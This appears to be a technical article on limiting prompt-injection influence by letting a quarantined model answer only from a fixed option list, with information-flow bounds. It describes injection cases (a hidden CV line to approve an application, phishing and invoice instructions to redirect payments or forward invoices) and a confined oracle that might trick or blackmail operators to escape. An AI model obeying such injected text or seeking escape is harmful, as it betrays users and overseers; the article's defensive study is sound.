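# Restricting a model's answers to a fixed set of choices to limit untrusted influence

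## Letting a model that reads untrusted text answer only from a fixed list

Assistants built on language models can use tools to send mail, edit calendars or pay bills. Much of the text they process comes from strangers, some of whom write it to take over the assistant. One protection is to let the model that reads this text answer only by picking from a short list of options, called the choice set, which the assistant's operators write before the text arrives. An attacker may still get the model to pick the wrong option, but cannot get it to output a sentence, address or command of the attacker's own. The list also limits the attacker's influence, meaning the information, in bits, that flows from attacker-controlled text to the answer the rest of the system receives. One pick from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a pick from four options carries at most 2 bits.

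### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in data so that a model reading the data departs from its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the developer's prompt p followed by the data d, and nothing stops d from containing instructions too.

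Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers fixed with queries that keep commands separate from data, so that the database engine never executes the data. Language models have no such separation. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully fix the weakness in these models, and advises them to put non-AI limits on what the system can do once an attacker has confused the model.

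*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make the reader's AI assistant summarise the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a fake priority item that changed a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

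Newer models are much harder to fool. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on one general test, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. These rates cover only the attacks that testers tried. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defended agent built from three models, reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in an established test suite without any added defence, but fell to some attacks in a new suite. A fixed list limits how much of an attack can get past the reading model, even when the attack has fooled that model.

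### Separating the model that reads from the program that acts

The fixed list is part of a larger design that is older than language models. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, into two processes. Such a program needs the highest privileges on the machine, so a programming error in it can give those privileges to anyone who connects. In the split version, an unprivileged process handles all the network traffic and must send a request to a second process, the monitor, for anything that requires privileges. The monitor keeps a table of the request types permitted at each stage and shuts down if it receives any other. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process gains only what the interface between the two processes offers, so that interface had to be designed with care. For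 instance, the unprivileged process can request a digital signature but not the private key that produces it.

Jacob and colleagues trace a family of defences against prompt injection to this "privilege separation". The simplest is the Dual LLM (large language model) pattern, which Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) for assistants that handle private mail. One model, the planner, takes the user's requests and has access to the tools, though an ordinary program can also fill this role. A second, the quarantined model, reads the untrusted text and has no tools or permissions. Willison advises expecting it to go rogue at any moment. Conventional software passes data between the two.

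Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The software fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The planner requests a summary of $VAR1, the quarantined model writes it, and the software stores the result as $VAR2. The planner then tells the software to display $VAR2 to the user. The planner has seen the two variable names but none of the email's text.

This works as long as the steps are the same whatever the email contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it for every possible state of the data. Forwarding a summary to a colleague meets this condition, because the planner can pass the text along under its variable name. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" does not, because different lists require different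 actions, and a planner that sees only $VAR1 cannot choose between them. The bug-fixing agent that Jacob and colleagues studied has the same problem. Anyone can file a bug report, so the report is untrusted, but a planner that knows nothing about its content has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files contains the bug.

Requests vary in how much they leave to the content the assistant reads. *Trident* describes two extremes. A request to message Jane that the user is 15 minutes late specifies the whole task. With "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote. Most of the difficulty lies between these extremes. In the paper's example, a manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some further requests, and the user asks the assistant to take care of it. An injected line gives new bank details. An assistant that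 fixed its whole plan before opening the email would not send the money to the attacker, but it also could not finish the job, because the job is described only in the email.

Some information about the content therefore has to reach the planner. Willison had already allowed one exception to his rule against this. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the software can check that its output is exactly one of them and then pass it on. Later designs made this exception central. Willison describes an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) in which an agent collects this month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant, yes or no.

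### An email assistant with four options

For example, an assistant might sort a small office's incoming mail. For each message, the quarantined model must choose one of four options: ignore it, file it, reply with a standard note, or escalate it to a person. The planner can be a few lines of ordinary code that look up the chosen option and carry it out.

The quarantined model receives the office's explanation of the four options, together with the message. The sender has complete control over the message, which can be long and can contain hidden text. It is prudent to assume that the sender knows the four options and has written the message with them in mind.

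The model that reads the message outputs only one of four options. The planner knows the message only by an identifier from the mail system, so "file" means moving that item to a folder the office has already named, and "reply" means sending a note the office has already written. The reply goes to the address in the mail server's record of the sender. If the assistant took the address from the body of the message instead, the sender could also choose where the reply goes, and the four-option limit would not restrict that choice.

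Suppose the message contains a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the quarantined model is fully compromised by it. The model still can't carry out the instruction or pass it on, because forwarding is not on the list and no option has room for an address. The sender can only control which of the four options is chosen, but that can still be useful. If a phishing email triggers the fourth option, escalation, it reaches a person with the assistant's implied recommendation, and that person reads the full text and may believe it. The fixed list limits what reaches the planner but doesn't protect the person who receives escalated messages.

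The protection depends on who wrote the list and when. Jacob and colleagues require the application's designer to specify the strings in advance and to vet each one for safety. An option reading "other (please explain)" would let free text through again. If the assistant assembled the list from the mail itself, for example by offering the subject lines of earlier messages as folder names, an attacker could also write one of the options and wait for the model to select it.

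### Secrets flowing out and influence flowing in

In computer security, confidentiality means keeping secrets from people who should not have them, and integrity means keeping untrusted material out of places where it can do damage. Costa and colleagues attach a label for each property to every piece of data their agent handles. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data, and an integrity label can list who may have written it. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines the two. If the lists instead name each document's possible writers, any of the four people may have written part of the combined text. Combining data can therefore shorten the list of permitted readers and lengthen the list of possible writers.

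When the email assistant acts on a message, it raises questions of both confidentiality and integrity. An outsider who watches what the assistant does with a private message learns something about that message, which is a matter of confidentiality. Integrity is also at issue, because a sender can influence what the assistant does by how they word the message.

Researchers can measure such flows with tools from quantitative information flow, a field that developed them to study how secrets leak. For example, each time a password check rejects a guess, the person guessing learns a little about the password, and the theory measures how much. To apply the theory to integrity, we treat the sender's text as the secret and the planner as the observer. The calculation is the same, but the result means something different because attackers choose their text to get the output they hope for, whereas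 a secret is fixed.

Costa and colleagues use capacity in this second way. When their planner needs a decision that depends on untrusted text, it can query a quarantined model for a true or false answer. The security policy may then allow consequential actions based on that answer, because untrusted influence on it cannot exceed 1 bit. Accepting the answer is an endorsement, an explicit decision to treat a value derived from untrusted data as trusted. The same policy would block those actions if they were based on an unrestricted string from the same source.

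### A misled model and a hostile one

So far we have assumed that the quarantined model is honest and the text is hostile, as most work on prompt injection does. Costa and colleagues, for example, trust the model and its configuration, and assume that the adversary can tamper only with outside data. Jacob and colleagues narrow the problem further by excluding inputs that merely mislead. An email that falsely reports a burst pipe contains no instruction, and a model that escalates it is doing its proper task on bad information. The bit limit covers both cases, because a lie and an injected command can each affect only which of the four options the model picks.

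The other case is a model that is itself untrustworthy, because somebody tampered with its training or because it pursues its own goals. Here the idea of a fixed list arose separately, in the literature on "oracles", AI systems confined so that they can act on the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle, if capable enough, might use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into releasing it. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything else, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its escape. If the oracle were free to say anything, it would choose that output.

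A "low-bandwidth oracle" has to choose its answer from a list L, from which the designers have excluded any answer that might lead to its release. In the extreme version, people ask it one question and it can answer only yes or no. With those answers excluded, the oracle's best option is to earn its reward by answering well. If L is a list of companies and the question is whose stock will do best over the coming week, the reward can be (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen stock's rank that week. The oracle earns 1 for choosing the best performer and 0 for choosing the worst.

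Armstrong and O'Rourke set two conditions. The oracle must optimize only the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. The question should also be one whose best answer stays the same once people hear it. For example, a forecast that a stock will rise can lead investors to buy it, in which case the oracle is causing the rise more than predicting it.

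Their argument requires every item on the list to be harmless, however short the list is. People have to judge that by reading the items, because counting bits can't establish it. A short list helps mainly because people can examine four or even forty options one at a time, which they can't do for every possible paragraph.

If everything else stays the same, the planner's next step can depend on the untrusted side only through the option it receives, so four options allow at most four different next steps. This limit holds however the model made its choice, whether an email persuaded it, a saboteur trained it to misbehave, or it simply read carelessly. The proofs in *Trident* likewise do not require any model to behave correctly, because a deterministic program checks each output of each model before it takes effect.

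Honest and hostile models call for different precautions. An honest model gives sensible answers about honest mail, so the office has to worry only about messages written to deceive. A hostile model can answer wrongly about any message, including one from an honest customer. It also must not serve as the planner, because the fixed list limits only what it can report from quarantine and doesn't restrict what it does with the tools. Developers often use the same model for both roles, as *Trident* does in its experiments. The office avoids this problem because its planner is a few lines of ordinary code.

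## How many bits a single choice can carry

A choice among the email assistant's four options carries at most 2 bits, but a sender may have much less influence because a quarantined model follows only some hidden instructions. Both the limit and the sender's actual influence can be calculated from a table of probabilities.

### The channel from messages to options

Researchers who study information flow treat any system that turns inputs into outputs as a channel. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) defines a channel as a finite set of inputs, a finite set of outputs and a matrix with one row per input and one column per output. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of output y when the input is x, so each row adds up to 1.

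For the email assistant, the table has a row for every possible message and a column for each of the four options. The number of rows is enormous but finite because mail servers limit message length. The office's instructions have no row because they stay the same from one message to the next. But the probabilities depend on both the instructions and the model, so changing either would require a new table.

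Four rows of the table might look like this, with made-up numbers. Each row is for a message that produces one of the options at least as often as any other message does.

| Message | Ignore | File | Reply | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text for "ignore" | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Best text for "file" | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Best text for "reply" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
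| Best text for "escalate" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A sender who wants the assistant to ignore a message can succeed 90% of the time, and one who wants an escalation can succeed 50% of the time. If the model always gave the same answer to the same message, every entry would be 0 or 1, and the channel would be deterministic.

### Mutual information and Shannon capacity

The older way to measure the flow through such a table comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in the 1940s. It requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the inputs. Uncertainty about an input X is then its entropy,

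H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value that is equally likely to be any of n possibilities has an entropy of log₂ n bits. An observer who sees the output Y usually has less uncertainty left. The average amount left is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), and the reduction is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

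*Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides from Aarhus University, gives the example of a program that copies the last five bits of a random 32-bit secret into its output. The program leaks 5 of the initial 32 bits of uncertainty, leaving 27.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the option minus the uncertainty that remains once the message is known. The entropy of a pick from k options is at most log₂ k, and H(Y|X) is never negative, so one pick carries at most log₂ k bits of mutual information, whatever the prior. If senders use the four messages in the table equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.63 bits, because the model often picks an option other than the one the sender wanted.

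The number of bits a choice carries depends heavily on the prior. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, consider a program that reports whether a guess matches a password. If the password is a random 64-bit string, the program leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because it will almost certainly report a mismatch. The same program leaks one bit if the prior makes a match and a mismatch equally likely.

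A sender who has found a phrase that makes the quarantined model escalate can cause the equivalent of a match at will. Because senders choose their words, a measure of influence must use the prior over messages that lets the most information through. An average over random messages would put the sender's influence close to zero, since random text would almost never contain the phrase. The maximum over all priors is called a capacity, and Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information that any prior gives.

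Shannon proved that this capacity is also the highest rate, in bits per use of the channel, at which a sender can transmit information with an arbitrarily small chance of error. The proof relies on the sender spreading a message over many uses, with redundancy to correct errors. If the model makes only one choice in response to an email, the email's sender can't do this.

### Smith's two programs

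In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith used two small programs to show that average bits can be a poor guide to the chance of guessing a secret in one try. The slides from Aarhus University reproduce his argument using a secret of 8m bits (64 bits when m = 8) whose values are all equally likely.

One program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs the number 1. The other program always outputs only the last nine bits of the secret.

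| | Divisibility program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | about 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage (defined below) | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

With the divisibility program, an observer learns all 64 bits one time in eight, which contributes 8 bits to the average leak. The other seven times, the observer learns only that the secret is not divisible by 8, which contributes the remaining 0.17 bits. The nine-bit program has higher mutual information, so it is worse by Shannon's measure. But an attacker who sees its output has one chance in about 36 quadrillion of guessing the secret, while the divisibility program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time.

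Fano's inequality, the usual tool for converting remaining entropy into a minimum chance of error, does not solve the problem. For the program that reveals five bits out of 32, it guarantees only that a single guess fails at least 81% of the time, when the actual failure rate is more than 99.999999%. Smith pointed out that nobody can strengthen the inequality much in general, because it is already nearly exact for the divisibility program.

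Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, attributes the problem to the purpose of mutual information. An average over many uses suits the study of communication, but an attacker may see only one output, and a cryptographic key that they can guess one time in eight is not secure. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) likewise credits Smith's examples with showing that Shannon-style measures could not explain whether a leak was damaging.

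### Measuring one guess directly

Smith's remedy was to start from the guess itself. The Bayes vulnerability V(X) is the chance that the best single guess of X is right, which is simply the probability of the most likely value. After seeing the option, the observer can choose a different best guess for each one. The chance of being right becomes

V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) C(x, y).

For each option y, the formula picks out the message x with the largest joint probability p(x) C(x, y), and then adds these probabilities over all the options. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which vulnerability has risen:

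leakage = log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)].

The name comes from min-entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined as −log₂ V(X). One bit of leakage means the observer's chance of guessing right has doubled.

When all secrets are equally likely and the program is deterministic, an observer who sees the output guesses one of the secrets that could have produced it. The chance of guessing correctly is the number of possible outputs divided by the number of secrets. Before the observer saw the output, the chance was one divided by the number of secrets, so the leakage is log₂ of the number of outputs. The nine-bit program has 2⁹ outputs and leaks 9 bits, as it did under mutual information. The divisibility program has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks about 61 bits, which leaves about 3 bits of uncertainty and matches the one-in-eight chance of a correct guess.

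The single-guess test is useful even when attackers can try again, because m guesses succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability. If an attacker has a good chance of succeeding within a realistic number of attempts, the chance of succeeding in one attempt must already be high enough to be a concern.

### Deriving min-capacity

The min-capacity of a channel is its largest min-entropy leakage under any prior distribution of messages. It can be calculated without searching through every distribution, using a formula that Mestel credits to Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique give the short argument for the formula.

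Let M(y) be the largest entry in column y, which is the highest probability that any message gives option y. Let S be the sum of these column maxima:

S = M(1) + M(2) + … + M(k).

For any message x and option y, the prior probability p(x) is at most V(X), and C(x, y) is at most M(y). Their product is therefore at most V(X) × M(y). Adding over the options gives

V(X|Y) ≤ V(X) × S.

So no prior allows the option to multiply the observer's chance of a correct guess by more than S. If all messages are equally likely, p(x) equals V(X) for every message, and the inequality becomes an equality. The largest possible factor is thus exactly S, and

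min-capacity = log₂ S.

Each M(y) is a probability, so it is at most 1. For a fixed list of k options, S is therefore at most k, and min-capacity is at most log₂ k. This limit holds regardless of the model's quality or honesty, and regardless of how long or cleverly written the message is. Min-capacity reaches the limit only if, for every option on the list, some message makes the model choose that option with certainty.

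S also can't fall below 1, because the entries in any row add up to 1 and each column's maximum is at least as large as that row's entry in the column. S equals 1 only when all the rows are identical, in which case the message has no effect on the answer and the min-capacity is zero.

In a deterministic channel, each column maximum is either 1 or 0, so S is the number of options that some message can produce. If no message could make the email assistant escalate, S would be 3 and the min-capacity would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

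Counting the possible outputs of ordinary software can be hard. Heusser and Malacaria used a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible executions, to test whether code could produce more than a chosen number of distinguishable outputs. One such check, on 237 lines of AppleTalk networking code from Linux, took an hour and 39 minutes. With a fixed list of answers, the designer sets the number of possible outputs in advance and doesn't need to analyse the model.

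Shannon capacity never exceeds min-capacity. To see why, write mutual information as the average, over messages and options, of

log₂ [C(x, y) / p(y)],

where p(y) is the overall probability of option y. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. Replacing C(x, y) with the column maximum M(y) can only increase the result. The average of M(y)/p(y), with each option weighted by its probability p(y), is the sum of the M(y), which is S. Hence I(X;Y) ≤ log₂ S for every prior, including the one that gives Shannon capacity. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, add that the two capacities coincide when the channel is deterministic.

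### From guessing a message to obtaining an option

So far the formula has described an observer who sees an option and guesses which message led to it. An attacker who wants influence works in reverse, starting with a desired option and looking for a message that will produce it.

Suppose chance assigns the sender one of the k options as a target, each with probability 1/k, and the sender then writes the best message for that target. If the target is y, the sender succeeds with probability M(y). Mixing several messages at random would not help, since an average can't exceed its largest member. Over all targets, the success rate is

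(M(1) + … + M(k)) / k = S/k = 2^(min-capacity) / k.

With k choices, a sender with no influence would hit the target by luck with probability 1/k. Min-capacity is exactly the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which influence multiplies this probability. Each additional bit doubles the sender's success rate, which reaches 100% at log₂ k bits.

Suppose the quarantined model answers only yes or no, and a sender can get whichever answer they want 90% of the time. Both column maxima are 0.9, so S is 1.8 and the min-capacity is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. Dividing 1.8 by 2 gives back the 90% success rate.

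The Shannon capacity of the same channel is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a 10% chance, about 0.47 bits. An operator who mistakenly used this capacity in the formula for the success rate would get 72% instead of the true 90%.

The difference arises because Shannon capacity counts only what a sender can communicate reliably, after using part of the channel to correct errors. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, show that Shannon capacity measures how much an observer's guesses improve only for things the observer can reconstruct reliably, so it underestimates leakage. An attacker who needs a single "yes" may accept a 10% risk of failure.

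For the four-option table, the column maxima are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 2.7, so the min-capacity is log₂ 2.7, or about 1.43 bits of a possible 2. The sender succeeds 67.5% of the time (2.7/4), compared with 25% by chance and 100% with complete control.

Real senders rarely target every option on the list equally often. If the target is option w with probability q(w), the success rate is the sum of q(w) × M(w), which is at most S times the largest q(w). This limit weakens as the target becomes more predictable. A sender who always wants the same option w succeeds with probability M(w), which is 90% for "ignore".

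An operator who wants to use 1.43 bits instead of 2 has to know the column maxima. Each M(y) is a maximum over every message anyone could write, and testers can try only some of them. If their best attack obtains an escalation 50% of the time, a better one may exist, so apart from sampling error the tests give only a lower bound on the sender's influence. Issa and colleagues found that the number of random observations needed to estimate this kind of leakage grows without limit as the rarest input becomes rarer. An effective attack may be extremely rare among all possible messages. The cap of log₂ k needs no such estimate, so it is safer to build on, even though it is often too high.

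### Attackers with other goals

Min-entropy leakage measures only how much an observer's chance of guessing the whole secret exactly improves. Smith compared the divisibility program with one that always reveals everything except the last three bits. By this measure, both leak about 61 of the 64 bits. But the divisibility program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time and very little otherwise, while the other program always leaves eight possible values. Which is worse depends on what the observer can do with partial knowledge.

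Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore let a function g(w, x) describe the attacker's gain from making guess w when the secret is x. The function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, one that gets part of it right, or one that identifies some property of it. It can also describe an attacker with several tries, if w stands for a set of guesses that counts as correct whenever it contains the secret. Before seeing the output, the attacker's best expected gain is

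V_g(X) = max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w, x).

After the output, the attacker can choose a new w for each option, and the best expected gain becomes

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x p(x) C(x, y) g(w, x).

The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the second quantity divided by the first. By the paper's main theorem on capacity, which later papers call the Miracle theorem, g-leakage is at most min-capacity for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

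The proof is surprisingly short. In the formula for V_g(X|Y), replace each C(x, y) with its column maximum M(y). Since no gain is negative, this can't make the total smaller. M(y) no longer depends on x or w, so it can move to the front of each term. What remains behind it is V_g(X), the best expected gain without the output. Adding over the options gives

V_g(X|Y) ≤ S × V_g(X).

When a model chooses among four options, seeing its choice can at most quadruple an observer's expected gain, whatever the observer hopes to learn.

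The condition that gains are non-negative matters. Suppose a secret has two equally likely values and an attacker may guess or stay silent. A correct guess gains 1, a wrong one loses 5, and silence gains nothing. Without further information, the attacker does best to stay silent, with an expected gain of 0. A channel that reveals the secret raises this to 1. The channel's min-capacity is only 1 bit and it only doubles the chance of guessing the secret, but no finite factor turns a gain of 0 into 1.

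A related result covers information that isn't in the message but influences the sender's choice of words, such as a password or a rival's plans. An observer may try to guess that hidden value from the option. According to the analysis by Issa and colleagues, seeing the option can't multiply the chance of a correct guess by more than S, however the sender links the hidden value to the text. For the same reason, the cap of k applies to a hostile quarantined model that tries to signal something through its pick.

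The theorem also has a counterpart for influence. Let u(w, y) be the sender's gain from option y in circumstances w, and suppose no gain is negative. The sender knows the circumstances and chooses the message accordingly. In any given circumstances, the expected gain is at most the sum over options of M(y) × u(w, y). Averaging over the circumstances gives the sum of M(y) × U(y), where U(y) is the average gain from option y. This is at most S times the largest U(y), so the sender's average gain is at most S times the gain from always getting the single option that is best on average. The bound limits only the multiple, and the gain from that one option may already be large.

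### What the same number of bits can mean

Because leakage in bits is a ratio, the same number can describe very different changes in an attacker's chance of success. In their paper on additive leakage, Alvim and colleagues give the example of 1,000 users who each have a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. The leakage is 10 bits whether the attacker wants all the passwords or needs only one, no matter whose. The chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for an attacker who wants all 1,000, which is still negligible, but from about one in a thousand to certainty for an attacker who needs only one.

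The paper therefore also studies the difference between the two chances. The difference is negligible for the attacker who wants everything and about 0.999 for the other attacker. Differences can mislead too, because a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is usually far more serious than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, although both add 0.3.

Without any influence, the choice matches a random target with probability 1/k, where k is the number of options on the list. One bit of min-capacity doubles that success rate, from 50% to 100% on a list of two options and from about 0.1% to 0.2% on a list of 1,024. An operator who quotes a number of bits should also give k, because the success rate depends on both.

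### Earlier work on measuring untrusted influence

Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009) measured influence in bits well before language models were used to process email. They were studying attacks that take over a running program. Defenders often use taint analysis, which marks every value that a program derives from untrusted input and raises an alarm if such a value determines which code runs next. The alarm is false when a harmless program uses a byte from a network request to choose among a few built-in routines.

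The three researchers used channel capacity to separate these cases. For a deterministic program, channel capacity is log₂ of the number of different values the input can produce. An attacker who can set a 32-bit address to any value has 32 bits of influence over it, while a request that can select one of eight routines has 3 bits. The eight routines are in effect a fixed list, since their author wrote them before the request arrived.

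Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, built a more general theory. They distinguish two kinds of damage, contamination and suppression. Contamination is the amount of information about untrusted inputs that a user can learn from the trusted inputs and outputs. Its formula is a mutual information,

I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input),

where the bar means that the user already knows the trusted input. Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" turns it into a standard formula for leakage. In the email assistant, the message is the untrusted input, the office's instructions are the trusted input and the chosen option is the trusted output. With the instructions fixed, the largest possible contamination is the Shannon capacity, so for the yes/no answer steered correctly 90% of the time it is about 0.53 bits.

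Suppression is the loss of information about the correct output. To distinguish it from contamination, Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that should only output a trusted value t. If a faulty version outputs t together with an untrusted value u, there is contamination without suppression, because a reader can still recover t. The contamination counts as damage even if the reader ignores u. A version that scrambles t with random noise suppresses information but can't be contaminated, because it has no untrusted input. If an attacker supplies the scrambling value, there is both suppression and contamination.

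### Where influence and leakage differ

Influence resembles leakage in reverse because the two share formulas, but they differ in practice. An average fairly describes the leakage of a random password, whereas influence should be measured as a capacity because senders choose their text.

Control also depends on what the attacker knows. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that takes one trusted bit and one untrusted bit, both random, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A user who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one from the output, so contamination is 1 bit. But an attacker who doesn't know the trusted bit can't steer the output, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever bit the attacker sends. For this attacker S is 1 and the min-capacity is zero, while for one who knows the trusted bit S is 2 and the min-capacity is 1 bit. Keeping the office's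 instructions secret might similarly make a sender's attacks less effective, but the cap of log₂ k holds even if the sender has read them.

Clarkson and Schneider looked for a counterpart to suppression in confidentiality and found none. The cap on influence does not limit suppression. Suppose the four options are each correct for a quarter of the office's mail, so that a perfect answer carries 2 bits about how to handle a message. A broken model that ignores its input conveys none of this, so all 2 bits are lost. Yet no sender has any influence over the answer, and the min-capacity is zero. An assistant can therefore have a low capacity and still be wrong most of the time.

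Adding random noise to limit a sender's influence creates the same conflict. People who publish statistical databases often add noise to protect the individuals in them, accepting less accurate data in return for more privacy. An office could try this against hostile senders by replacing one in five of the model's picks with a random option. In the four-option table, the column maxima would fall to 0.77, 0.61, 0.53 and 0.45, and the sender's success rate would fall from 67.5% to 59%. However, a random option is wrong three times out of four, so the assistant would mishandle 15% of the honest messages that the model would have handled correctly.

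## How the list is enforced and what else gets through

The cap of log₂ k bits holds only if the planner receives one of k values from the quarantined model and nothing else. A model prompted to answer with one of four words may not comply after reading a hostile message. Ordinary software around the model therefore has to enforce the list and stop errors, delays and other by-products of an answer from carrying extra information.

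### From the message to the answer

The office first writes a schema (a machine-readable description of the permitted answers) for the email assistant. It lists four strings: "ignore", "file", "reply" and "escalate". The quarantined model then reads the message.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder first sets the probability of every token that would violate the schema to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the option "escalate" is two tokens, "esc" and "alate", and each of the other three options is one token. The decoder allows four tokens at the first step. If it picks "esc", it next allows only "alate", and after that only the marker that ends the answer.

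Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model likely to write "Forward the last ten invoices". The model might give "Forward" a probability of 97%, "ignore" 1.5%, and the first tokens of the other three options 0.5% each. After masking, "ignore" has 50% and the others have about 17% each. The model can't write the command, but the planner still receives a normal-looking option, with no sign that the model would probably have written the command without the mask.

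The mask works even on a hostile model because it is part of the decoder, not the model. Jacob and colleagues use the "structured outputs" feature that most model providers offer, so they depend on the provider to apply the mask correctly. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the software also has to discard that reasoning, because it is free text from a model that has read the message.

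A second program can check the model's output without relying on the decoder. If the output exactly matches one of the four strings, the program sends the planner a number from 0 to 3. The planner never receives the output itself.

The check needs a rule for outputs that aren't on the list. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a check that maps each tool request from a model to an entry in a declared set D or to a single "deny" symbol. Processing an output can't add information about the input, so one request carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, however the model behaves. For the email assistant, a separate "invalid" result would raise the cap from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32. If the check instead turns every invalid output into "escalate", the planner still receives only four possible values and the cap stays at 2 bits.

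A small set of values also makes a system easier to verify. With ten permitted requests and one denial, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight requests. Metere points out that a program can examine all of them.

### Ranking types by capacity

In the email assistant, people write the schema before any mail arrives. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' agent, the planner is a language model that writes a schema for each question it sends to the quarantined model. Constrained decoding enforces the schema. The planner can write schemas safely only while it has not read untrusted text, since an attacker could use that text to influence them. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted tool results in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does.

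FIDES then records how much the answer could carry. Its designers arrange types in a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a lowest element that is at or above both, called their join:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A value's type determines how much information it can carry. A bool (true or false) carries at most 1 bit, an enum (a choice from listed strings) with three values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a string has no limit. Each piece of data gets a label that combines a security label with a type. If the planner extracts a yes/no decision from an untrusted public web page, the result is labeled "untrusted, public, bool". The type lets a policy endorse this 1-bit answer for use in consequential actions while blocking a string from the same page.

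The lattice ranks single answers but does not add up the information they carry. The join of two bools is a bool, even though two yes/no answers can carry 2 bits, so a planner that has received ten such answers still has the type bool in its label. Limiting the total requires a separate counter.

Some designs don't allow endorsement. In the agent that *SPA* describes (Girrens and Wang, 2026), an answer from the quarantined model keeps the low integrity of the text it came from, whatever its type. Any step that runs only because of that answer also gets low integrity. If the email assistant followed this rule and its mail tool required trusted input, the plan "if the answer is 'reply', send the standard note" would fail the check before it ran. The rule closes the 1-bit gap that FIDES leaves open, but it blocks many legitimate plans, because real tasks often depend on outside information.

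### Numbers and lists of numbers

Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model return four types: integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), booleans and enums. It can combine several of them in one structured answer, which they call a handoff. They argue that these types are safe because an instruction needs free text, so a number can't contain an injected command.

The set of possible answers can still be large. A 64-bit integer has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so it can carry 64 bits, and a 64-bit floating-point number can carry almost as many. An integer with no stated range can carry any number of bits. With two digits for each letter, a 200-digit integer can spell out 100 letters. A planner that is ordinary code would never decode the letters, but a language model might.

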